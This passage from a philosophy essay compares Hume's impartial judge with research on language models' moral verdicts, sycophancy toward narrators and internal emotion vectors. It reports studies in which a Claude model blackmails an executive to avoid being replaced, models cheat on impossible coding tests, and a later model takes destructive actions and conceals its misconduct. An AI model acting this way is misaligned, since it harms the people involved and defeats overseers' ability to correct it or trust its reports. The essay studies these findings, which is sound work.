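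The emotional variant is closer to a Humean test, since it is meant to make the suffering seem more vivid without changing the outcome. On Hume's account, vivid suffering arouses more sympathy, as the local bully arouses more resentment than Nero, but the judge should allow for this. But a vivid description can also add information. Screams are evidence of how frightened the hostages are, and a judge who had underestimated their fear would have good reason to change the verdict. The consequentialist variant has the same problem to a greater degree. Pointing out the benefit should change a careful judge's verdict only if the original dilemma did not already imply it, since only then has the judge learned something relevant.

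Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. An example would be mentioning the colour of the hostages' coats. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of a shift comes from the meaning of the added words and how much from adding any words at all.

The survey does not set the standard for a corrected verdict. Hume expects people's first reactions to depend on closeness, so their 12-point shift may include the bias that the general point of view should remove. A model that shifted exactly as people do would reproduce any such bias along with any proper concern for family duties.

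In one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, Sauter and Schirmer also found directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to the three kinds of context. Subtracting a direction shrank the shift and eventually reversed it, and adding the direction enlarged it. The procedure is rather like Hume's correction for nearness, but someone must decide how much to subtract. Sauter and Schirmer leave this open, and say that developers might want a model to refuse dilemmas altogether, follow rules strictly, or weigh circumstances as people do.

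### A story told in joy or in remorse

A judge's verdict should also stay the same when the judge's mood changes. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, came close to testing this. From an internet forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, they chose 4,678 situations on which moral opinion is divided. They had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each, one with a pleasant emotion and one with an unpleasant emotion. In one example, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet, "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

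Pleasant emotions generally raised the ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them. The ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, moved the most, by an average of 1.21 points upwards and 1.15 downwards. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash moved much less, and larger models generally gave steadier ratings than smaller ones.

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups that differ by a few words. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion led the models to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20 per cent of cases. People who rated the situations for comparison showed no such systematic shifts.

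However, the emotion in these stories belongs to the narrator, and Hume would let it count as a sign of character. A parent who is sad when punishing a child may have a different character from one who enjoys it. Two results fit this interpretation. Remorse raised the ratings although it is unpleasant, and relief lowered them although it is pleasant. Remorse suggests a conscience, while relief may suggest that the narrator was glad to be rid of somebody.

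The general pattern does not fit it. People do not usually think better of a doubtful act because the person enjoyed it. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models learned from their training text to associate emotional words with moral evaluations. If so, the tone of a description can distort a model's verdict much as a bad mood distorts a person's, whether or not the model has moods. To test the effect of the judge's own mood, an experimenter would have to change the model's internal state instead of the story, and emotion vectors are one way to do that.

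### Siding with whoever tells the story

The most direct test of a model's standpoint is to keep the dispute the same and change who describes it. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 1,591 disputes from "Am I the Asshole", the forum that Saim and Jiang used, where readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. In each dispute the readers had cleared the poster, and GPT-4o retold the story from the other side. In one original post, the narrator refuses to help a mother who has said "you know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it.

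The models had to judge, with a single label, whether the narrator was at fault. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of the disputes. The rate was 15 per cent for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Sycophancy is the researchers' term for this tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

The "continual contradictions" that Hume wanted to prevent (T 3.3.1.15) arise between people who each judge from a single position. A model that clears both parties to a quarrel gives contradictory judgments by itself, because it adopts the position of whoever consults it. Suppose a shopkeeper who lost customers and the rival who took them both describe their quarrel to the same model. If each gets the answer that the other is to blame, they will return to the quarrel more confident but with no common standard for settling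 it.

Some of these double acquittals may be fair. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52 per cent of the retold stories had lost important details, and a model cannot hold an insult against the narrator if the story leaves it out. When only the faithful retellings were counted, the rate of siding with both parties fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The models also could not choose the forum's separate verdict for disputes in which nobody is at fault.

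Models do not seem to side with narrators as a favour to the user. When Cheng and colleagues removed the user from the story by rewriting the posts in the third person, the verdicts hardly changed. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40 to 35 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67 to 68. However, the share of disputes in which the larger Llama model gave emotional support to both sides fell from 57 to 4 per cent. This support seems to have depended on the user being part of the story, but the model's verdicts still depended mostly on whose account it was reading.

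This suggests that the models accept a narrator's choice and description of the facts. Hume's judge would have to go beyond the narrator's account and work out how the conduct affected the other people involved. A model could fail to do this without favouring anyone, by reasoning only from what the narrator says.

Other results show that training and deliberation can reduce the failure. When Cheng and colleagues trained models to favour particular values, the one trained to favour responsibility sided with both parties in only 23 per cent of disputes. Wang compared two DeepSeek models and found a rate of 49 per cent for R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 66 per cent for V3, which does not.

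Cheng and colleagues also scored single replies for emotional support, vagueness and acceptance of the narrator's assumptions. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes another test of sycophancy, objects that these scores count warmth against a model, but it treats the paired stories as a more direct measure. The objection also matters for Hume's standard, because kindness towards the narrator need not affect the verdict. A friend can comfort someone who has behaved badly and still tell them that they were wrong.

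Newer models have the same problem. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026), Klem and Peters gave 1,000 pairs of stories to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model received them through both the company's public chat website and its programming interface, which software developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 82.3 per cent of disputes through the programming interface, but in 43 per cent on the website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website.

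Chance does not explain these differences. Klem and Peters put every story to the websites three times, and all three attempts gave the same result in 91.4 per cent of cases. They note that companies add their own instructions and other features to the websites, but the study's design could not show which of these mattered. They suggest that the emphasis on social harmony in Chinese culture may partly explain DeepSeek's consistency on its website, but culture alone would not explain why the same model was so inconsistent through the programming interface. At least for now, we cannot tell from a model's name alone what standpoint its verdicts come from, because the product around it can change them.

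Some experiments have varied who the user is. Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which sycophancy differed between Arabic and English, and other work in which models were especially sycophantic towards users they took to be Hispanic. A test closer to Hume's remark about judging alike "in China as in England" would keep the conduct the same and vary both its setting and the language of the question. For instance, an experimenter could describe a quarrel over water between an Egyptian farmer and an Ethiopian one, and ask about it in Arabic and in Amharic. An impartial judge would blame the same farmer both times. To test for self-interest, the experimenter could attribute the same misconduct either to the company that built the model or to a competitor.

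### Right verdicts and good reasons

A model that passed all these tests might still have learned only to predict people's verdicts and to ignore who is asking. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a system that predicts people's answers to arithmetic questions. The system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger, and even perfect predictions would not show that it understood arithmetic.

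Most research is open to this objection. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that all but one test verdicts. Three-quarters compare the verdicts with a reference answer, often one that paid volunteers supplied. Snoswell and colleagues think comparing verdicts with a reference answer is a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, though Hume is more hopeful about agreement. They would prefer to ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether it can give adequate reasons and whether its mistakes are understandable. Only 28 of the papers examined consistency, the criterion closest to Hume's requirement.

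Kilov and colleagues designed a test that divides moral reasoning into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a story, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall conclusion and saying what further information would help. They collected answers from six models and from members of the public, and about 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. On 12 dilemmas from published research, every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks.

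The researchers then wrote 12 new stories with no morally loaded words and with the relevant facts mixed in among many irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating a lay answer on this task was about 53 per cent for the published dilemmas and 41 per cent for the new stories. The models did about as well as the public at explaining why features mattered and at drawing conclusions. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any task.

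The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. *MoReBench*, which Sauter and Schirmer cite as another test of the quality of moral reasoning, appeared in 2026.

The second experiment bears on McDowell's doubt that someone who does not share the point of a moral word could apply it to new cases. Some models did have trouble identifying what mattered in unfamiliar stories, as he would expect, but GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 showed no significant disadvantage. Sympathy might help a human judge most in noticing what matters. The patient's fear strikes the onlooker at Hume's surgical operation, so he does not have to search for morally relevant features.

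None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its verdict. An experimenter could test this by removing a stated reason. If a model recommends reporting a burglar because the residents might be hurt, the experimenter can change the scenario so that the house is empty and see whether the recommendation weakens or the model gives a different reason for the same answer. On Hume's view, people often mistake a calm passion for reasoning, so human judges might also do badly on such a test.

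## Do language models have anything that does the work of sympathy?

Comparisons of Hume's judge with a language model usually assume that the model has no sympathy to correct. Psychologists' distinction between cognitive empathy (working out what another person feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) helps to test this assumption. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports standard psychological tests of both in several language models. The models did well on cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy.

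Tests of this kind depend on what a model writes, and a model might write that it shares someone's grief only because people write such things. Better evidence would come from activity inside the network, where several research groups looked for emotions in 2026.

### How researchers found emotion vectors

As a language model reads each word, it computes long lists of numbers that it uses to predict what comes next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched these numbers for traces of emotion. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. Each story was about a character who felt the emotion, but the story could not name it.

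The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over all the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions from each of these averages, which removed whatever the stories had in common. For example, if the activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged 5 and 9 in the stories about fear and 5 and 4 across all the stories, the subtraction would leave 0 and 5, so only the second number would distinguish fear. The result is the emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Finally, the researchers removed patterns that also varied in dialogues without emotional content.

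They could then measure how active each vector was when the model read new text. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller, for back pain. As the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Only the number in the message had changed, so the vectors were responding to what the message meant, not just to emotional words.

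The vectors also form a map like the one psychologists use for human emotions. Its main dimension, from unpleasant to pleasant, correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words, where 1 would be a perfect match, and another, for intensity, correlates at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the map surprising, because the emotion words alone might produce a similar one.

### How the vectors affect preferences

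A map of emotions could exist in a network without influencing anything it does. To test for influence, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The larger the gap between two activities' ratings, the more often the model should choose the higher-rated one. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

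The researchers then measured the vectors' activation while the model read each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74. So the model tended to prefer activities that activated "blissful" and to avoid those that activated "hostile".

To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers used steering, adding a vector to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an alternative from 50 to about 77 per cent, and a loss of 303 would lower it from 50 to about 15 per cent. Across 35 vectors, those with stronger correlations also tended to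 have larger effects.

Some of this effect may come from the model misunderstanding the activity. When the researchers added a moderate amount of the "blissful" vector and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength they used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. On Hume's account, a person who approved of a swindler after mistaking him for a benefactor would need to correct the factual mistake first. The correlations do not have this problem, because the researchers measured them without steering, but correlations cannot show that the vectors caused the preferences.

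### Whose emotion does the model represent?

Sympathy begins with somebody else's feeling, so it matters whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog had died that morning, and in another, the user's son had graduated at the top of his class. Just before the model replied, vectors that fitted the message, such as "sad" for a loss, were active. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages. The researchers take this as a sign that the model tends to reply with empathy.

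In most of these cases the user's emotion resembled the tone of a suitable reply, so the researchers wrote eight messages where the two should differ. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. Vector activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with activity just before the reply. The "loving" vector became more active between the two points in all eight cases. The later activity also predicted the reply's emotional content better than the earlier activity did, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59.

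The researchers next studied dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with each speaker's emotion chosen independently. From these dialogues they computed separate vectors for the person's emotion and the assistant's, during both the person's turns and the assistant's.

They found two sets of vectors, one for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other party's. Suppose an angry customer writes to a calm assistant. During the customer's message, the model represents anger with the present-speaker set and calm with the other-speaker set. During the assistant's reply, the two emotions swap sets. The sets are nearly at right angles, so activity in the present-speaker vector for fear is almost no guide to activity in the other-speaker vector for fear. Yet both sets are arranged in the same way, with similar emotions close together. The vectors from the original stories resemble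 the present-speaker set.

Neither set of vectors is specific to the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues obtained very similar vectors when they replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no vectors specific to the model's own character, though they could not rule them out. The other-speaker vectors also seem to partly represent how the present speaker might react to the other's emotion. They suggest that the model may contain circuits that regulate the emotional course of a conversation.

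### How much of Hume's mechanism is there?

In Hume's example of a surgical operation, an onlooker infers the patient's fear, conceives it as the patient's, and then comes to feel it. There is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does something like the first step. Like the onlooker, the model responded both to signs of a feeling, such as users' descriptions of their distress, and to its causes, such as the size of a dose.

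The "terrified" vector could even respond to a danger that the user did not feel. In one message, a user said they felt "really great" after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and wanted more. The vector was more active at this dose than at 1,000 milligrams. Similarly, Hume observes in his discussion of compassion (T 2.2.7) that we pity a captive infant prince more because the child does not understand his own misery.

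The evidence also supports the next stage, conceiving a feeling as someone else's. In conversations, the other-speaker vectors represent an emotion as the other speaker's. The researchers also tested 16 short texts they had written, in which two people had different emotions. When a text referred back to one person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

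In the final stage, the model's representation of a user's fear would have to produce the same fear in the character it is playing, and the experiments do not show this. After a message from a frightened or unhappy user, the "loving" vector was among those that became more active, which suggests care rather than shared distress. A good nurse may also treat a frightened patient kindly without being frightened, but Hume would say that even the nurse's kindness came from having earlier shared the patient's pain. A model could go straight from recognising distress to writing a caring reply, because people write such replies and its developers reward them.

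Hume's claim that an idea of fear can become fear just by becoming livelier also fits these results poorly. The model represents another speaker's fear and the present speaker's fear in different directions, so strengthening one would not turn it into the other. Sofroniew and colleagues also did not find a privileged place for the model's own character, which might have served the same function as the vivid awareness of self in Hume's account.

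An experimenter could look for the final stage more directly by varying resemblance, which strengthens sympathy on Hume's account. If the model represented its own character as more afraid after a message from another AI system than after the same message from a human, that would be some evidence of the process he describes. The experimenter would also have to suppress the model's representation of the other party's fear and check that its representation of its own character's fear then declined.

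One experiment shows why the same vector being active for two characters is not enough to establish sympathy. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant, which learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the "desperate" vector became active as the model read the executive's pleas for secrecy, and again when it considered its own position and decided to blackmail him. If the model had shared his desperation in Hume's sense, it would have had a motive to spare him. Instead, the vector seems to have followed the assistant's own predicament.

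Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues for caution about such results because a network uses its representations of meaning to predict text, so changing one will change the text whether or not the network has an emotion of its own. On this view, better evidence would be a state that followed the system's own history and could not be explained entirely by the emotion concepts in its training text.

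### Does the emotion last?

Hume expects a passion to outlast its cause. At T 2.3.9.12 he compares the mind, in its passions, to a string instrument, whose notes fade slowly after each stroke, rather than a wind instrument, which falls silent when the player stops blowing. The emotion vectors are more like the wind instrument. Sofroniew and colleagues describe them as "locally scoped", meaning that they track the emotion most relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the vectors may represent her grief during the story and the assistant's cheerfulness after it.

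The researchers also looked for a lasting state. They trained a program to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including emotions that were hidden or unrelated to the conversation. When characters hid their emotions, the program was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned peculiarities of the training examples.

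*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a user's message remained detectable in a model's activity for hundreds of words or word pieces of its reply. This trace need not be a continuing mood, because a language model can consult earlier text at every step and could work out the relevant emotion afresh each time. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore question whether it is fair to require lasting emotional states of such a machine.

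The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people feeling an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions may work very differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

### Emotions or kinds of situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may instead track kinds of situation that people usually describe in emotional words. For example, people often use the language of desperation when they write about someone who is running out of options. A network that had learned to represent this situation would appear to have a "desperate" vector, even if it organised its activity by features such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching.

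Part of Peiris's evidence comes from coding tasks with tests that no honest program could pass. When Sofroniew and colleagues added "desperate", the model cheated far more often, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but the reasoning became agitated and full of capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, more desperation should also have made the model sound desperate.

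Peiris also draws on Anthropic's April 2026 report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for pleasant emotions made that model more likely to take destructive actions, while vectors for unpleasant ones made it stop and think. Vectors for traits such as perfectionism, which is not an emotion, also restrained it. In another case, the model failed to prove something unprovable and then settled on a trivial, incorrect proof. Its "desperate" vector became less active, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors more active. Peiris thinks this is odd if the vectors are emotions, because the model had achieved nothing.

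The wrong proof is weak evidence, since people also feel satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe to be sound. Hume allows that joy or despair can rest on a false belief (T 2.3.3.6). The case would be stranger if the network also represented the proof as a failure. The restraining effect of perfectionism is harder to explain as emotion. A defender could reply that caution has many causes and that different unpleasant emotions affect people differently. Peiris fairly objects that a theory which allows every such pattern is hard to refute.

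Peiris proposes deciding between the explanations by measuring the emotion vectors on occasions when Mythos Preview concealed its own misconduct. Anthropic had analysed these occasions with a different method, in which a program finds recurring patterns in a network's activity without starting from a list of emotions. The patterns included ones for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment patterns were active, something outside those vectors would be guiding the behaviour. Researchers could also check whether patterns associated with cheating appear before "desperate" rises, which would suggest that the desperation is only a by-product. Peiris notes that Anthropic may already have run the emotion measurements without reporting them.

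A flat result would show that emotion vectors fail to account for some important behaviour, but they might still represent emotions elsewhere. For sympathy, a more useful test would keep the situation fixed and vary the feeling. Suppose two tenants receive the same eviction notice. One writes that she is terrified, and the other that she is delighted to have a reason to leave. A vector that followed feelings would respond differently to the two messages, while one that followed situations would respond mostly to the notice. Existing results are mixed. The "terrified" vector followed the Tylenol overdose and not the user's good mood, as Peiris would expect. But when a user said only that they did not feel a certain emotion, without describing a situation, the model's later processing reduced the matching vector almost to zero.

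The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a different objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They argue that emotions serve both to interpret situations and to reorganise a creature's thought and action in response. For example, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to flee. They find some evidence of interpretation in Claude but none of reorganisation. They also note that brain activity during fear varies considerably between people and occasions, so a fixed vector looks to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like fear.

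Goldenberg and Gross's claim that the model's attention does not narrow goes beyond what the Anthropic study measured. A network's structure is fixed while it runs, but how much it draws on each earlier word depends on its current activity, so a vector could in principle change what the model attends to. Goldenberg and Gross would accept evidence that the vectors cause sustained changes in attention, speed and readiness to act. They do not require the model to have a body or conscious feeling.

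### Results from other models

Several replications suggest that the map of emotions is common to many language models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The pleasant–unpleasant dimension correlated with human ratings at 0.72. The intensity dimension also appeared, but not reliably enough for Hollowell to count it as replicated. Part of the map was already present in the numbers the model assigns to individual words before it processes their context. The map therefore partly reflects how emotion words are related, as Sofroniew and colleagues had expected.

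In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared small models from six families and found nearly the same arrangement of 21 emotions in five of them, even in models that behaved very differently. But small changes in the method of extracting vectors could remove almost all agreement between two sets of results.

Fewer replications have tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found the correlation between emotion vectors and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, repeated the blackmail experiment with 100 trials in each condition. The model chose blackmail in 86 per cent of trials without steering, 89 per cent with the "desperate" vector added and 82 per cent with the "calm" vector added. These differences are in the expected direction,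 but chance could easily produce them. No other model has therefore yet convincingly shown the large effects on behaviour found in Claude.

Steering towards empathy has also had limited effects. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) located directions for recognising a person's feelings and for responding to them emotionally. Steering with the response directions only partly shifted an automatic grader's scores for emotional response.

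### Could a calm passion be a functional state?

Hume's account of calm passions, which people know mostly by their effects, might allow a stronger conclusion. Someone could argue that any state with the right causes and effects is a calm passion, whether or not anyone feels it. On this functional reading, benevolence would be whatever state arises when someone needs help and inclines an agent to give it. Claude's emotion vectors would then be candidates, because they respond to the meaning of a situation and influence what the model does. Adding "desperate" even increased cheating without visible agitation. (The "calm" vector is not itself evidence for this argument. It represents the emotion of calmness, whereas Hume's calm passions include any quiet passion.)

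Hume's remarks on liveliness give the functional reading some support. At T 1.3.7.7 he writes that a belief, unlike a fiction, governs our actions and has more influence on the passions. If liveliness is just influence, and an impression differs from an idea only in liveliness, then a representation of fear with enough influence over conduct would be an impression of fear.

But in the same passage Hume says that a belief feels different from a fiction. He uses influence to describe a difference that he thinks everyone has experienced. His remark about calm passions likewise explains how people find out that they have them, not what those passions are. Calm passions are still impressions for Hume, and a passion that nobody felt at all would not be an impression. The functional reading is therefore better understood as a revision of Hume's theory than as an interpretation of it.

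Someone who accepted the revision would still need to find a state with the effects of moral approval. Sofroniew and colleagues measured preferences between activities, while Hume's approval is directed at a person's character and sets aside the judge's own interest. Their list of 171 words includes "contemptuous" and "indignant" but neither "approving" nor "admiring". The "loving" vector has effects closer to partiality. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally explained politely that the matches were probably coincidences, but with the "loving" vector added, it praised the user's "gift". If that vector serves some of the functions of sympathy, it is the kind of sympathy that Hume's judge has to correct.

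Researchers could test approval by giving the model descriptions of honest and cruel strangers, finding the vectors that become active, and suppressing them. If the model still praised the honest strangers and blamed the cruel ones, its verdicts would not depend on those vectors. If it still understood what the strangers had done but no longer ranked one above another, the vectors would be producing a ranking that Hume thought only sentiment could produce.

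## Is the standard set by an ideal observer or by ordinary people?

To test whether a system judges from the general point of view, researchers would need to know whose approval its verdicts should match. The standard might be the reactions of a perfect judge, who knows everything and favours nobody, or those of ordinary people who have set aside their own situations as well as they can. It cannot be people's first reactions, because Hume thinks these vary with people's own interests and how close they are to the person they are judging. Researchers could check a system's predictions about ordinary people by asking some, but they cannot ask a perfect judge.

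### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known account of a perfect judge, whom he called the ideal observer. On his theory, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Richard Brandt took this reaction to be a feeling of approval. The act is right because the observer would approve of it, not because the observer detects a rightness that was already there.

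Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list the six traits that Firth gave this observer:

- omniscience about non-ethical facts;
- "omnipercipience", the ability to imagine and use all those facts at once;
- disinterestedness, so that no person or thing gets priority just for being that particular one;
- dispassionateness;
- consistency;
- normality in every other respect, which means being otherwise like an average human being.

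Firth restricts the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts to avoid circularity. If the observer already knew which acts were right, its reactions could not explain what makes them right. Restricting its knowledge to the morally relevant facts would also have been circular, because Firth would first have had to decide which facts those were. The observer therefore has to know every non-ethical fact, and Firth accepted that any plausible account of it would be "a partial description of God".

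Giubilini and Savulescu take "dispassionate" to mean unaffected by emotions, including love and compassion. But an observer with no feelings could not react with approval, so on Brandt's version the word must exclude only feelings that distort judgment, such as jealousy or personal hatred. A system without feelings might come close to Firth's first five traits but would still lack the sixth, normality, because a normal human being feels approval and disapproval. It would therefore not be an ideal observer, and could at most predict how one would react.

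Many philosophers have read Hume as an early ideal observer theorist. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, names Firth himself and John Rawls among them, and thinks the temptation to read Hume this way is almost irresistible. Hume defines virtue by a spectator's approval, and if any spectator would do, the approval of bigots would make bigotry a virtue. So it is natural to suppose that he means a spectator who has all the facts and no prejudices.

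### Sayre-McCord's case for an ordinary standpoint

Sayre-McCord rejects this reading because of the problem the general point of view is supposed to solve. People who judge from their own positions come into conflict, even when they are not selfish. For example, a man acting out of love for his own child may treat another child in a way that child's father objects to. People need a standard that stays the same over time, gives everyone the same answer and is one they can actually use.

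Sayre-McCord thinks we could not use an ideal observer's verdicts, even though they would presumably be steady and unambiguous. We lack the knowledge and psychological equipment to take up the observer's position, and we cannot work out how it would react. Suppose two parents disagree about a strict headteacher. One expects her pupils to be grateful to her in thirty years, and the other expects them to be timid all their lives. An omniscient observer would know which parent was right, but each parent would expect the observer to agree with them, so appealing to the observer would not settle their disagreement.

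On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume's standpoint does not require full knowledge, complete impartiality or attention to the effects on everyone. The parents need to consider only how strictness like hers usually affects the pupils, staff and families who deal with her. They may still disagree, but they can visit the school and talk to the same people.

Sayre-McCord compares the moral standard with the standard for colour, which is how things look in daylight to people with normal sight. A creature that could see ultraviolet light might distinguish more shades than we do, but a standard based on its eyesight would not help anyone describe a lost coat. He adds that we might well change the standard if human beings evolved to see ultraviolet.

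He concedes that the argument is not conclusive. If everyone did their best to estimate the ideal observer's response, their estimates might agree well enough to resolve their conflicts. He doubts it, because people who disagree about a character's actual effects are almost certain to disagree about what the observer would see. He also mentions Simon Blackburn's suggestion that the ideal observer could respond to the usual effects of a type of character and ignore the actual consequences in each case. This would make the observer easier to predict, but mainly by making it more like Hume's judge.

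A utilitarian might object that a standard that ignores the pains and pleasures of animals or distant people is too narrow. Sayre-McCord replies that the utilitarian must explain why we should care about those beings if neither sympathy nor any other sentiment extends to them. This is a fair reply on Hume's behalf, though it will not satisfy anyone who thinks suffering matters whether or not people care about it.

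*On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) defends the ideal observer against Sayre-McCord. We can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate, so we might also predict an ideal observer's reactions without being able to take up its position. Most cases do not depend on obscure facts. We have no reason to think, for example, that the observer's opinion of a white lie would depend on the weather on a distant planet. We can also learn from admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who set up a house for the homeless in New York during the Great Depression. Since she was well informed and virtuous, a virtuous ideal observer would probably approve of the causes she took up. Besides, Firth was explaining what makes moral judgments true, not telling people to imagine being omniscient whenever they make one.

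This reply shows that, on Firth's theory, people could know a good deal about right and wrong. It is less effective against Sayre-McCord's point about conflict, because we can predict the observer's reaction most confidently in cases where we already agree, such as torture, and least confidently in the disputes that a common standard is supposed to settle.

The example of the bat also suggests that a system without feelings could predict an ideal observer's approval. A system much better than people at tracing consequences might even give us access to the observer's verdicts, and on Sayre-McCord's analogy with ultraviolet light, we might then have reason to raise our standard. But we could not check its predictions in hard cases, and rival systems would have to agree. At present, even a single model can give different verdicts on its website and through its programming interface, as Klem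 and Peters found.

### The humanity that everyone shares

In the Enquiry, Hume's description of the common point of view relies on what he calls humanity, a concern for the good of others that he thinks nobody wholly lacks. Ben-Moshe notes that this description does not mention the narrow circle. At EPM 9.6 Hume contrasts humanity with ambition. Ambitious men want different things, because each wants his own success, but humane people all want others to do well. Hume concludes that "the humanity of one man is the humanity of every one". Humanity may be weaker than vanity or ambition, but a speaker who appeals to it can expect everyone to agree.

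Hume makes this claim only about human beings, and only while the human heart is "compounded of the same elements as at present". It does not extend to every possible observer, so it favours a standard based on ordinary people.

Ben-Moshe doubts that the sentiment of humanity can produce the agreement Hume expects. If this sentiment is just sympathy, it will vary with distance, and if it is benevolence, some people have much more of it than others. Hume could reply that he claims only that everyone shares it "in some degree". People with different amounts of benevolence can all prefer a kind employer to a cruel one. They may still disagree about how much better the kind employer is, or about which of two employers is better when each is kind to different people.

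Hume also links the standard to conversation, though it is unclear which comes first. Taylor holds that people construct the common point of view by talking and arguing. Ben-Moshe points out that Hume may instead mean that people adopt a common standard because they want to be able to converse. An outsider could learn a standard that already exists, as one learns a system of weights and measures, but if people are still constructing it, anything that joins their conversations may change it.

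### The judges in "Of the Standard of Taste"

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume considers why some people's feelings should count for more than others'. He thinks it is as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton as to think a molehill as high as a mountain. This needs explaining, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so everyone's feelings about a poem might seem equally right. Hume's answer is that few people are in a fit state to feel what a work is suited to make them feel. The standard is the joint verdict of judges who have good sense, delicacy of sentiment, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

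The essay is mostly about art, but Hume often compares virtue with beauty, and Ben-Moshe thinks the account can be extended to morals. It would then differ importantly from the account in the Treatise, where almost anyone can take up the general point of view. Still, Hume's judges are not ideal observers in Firth's sense. Hume says they are rare, but other people easily recognise them by their sound understanding.

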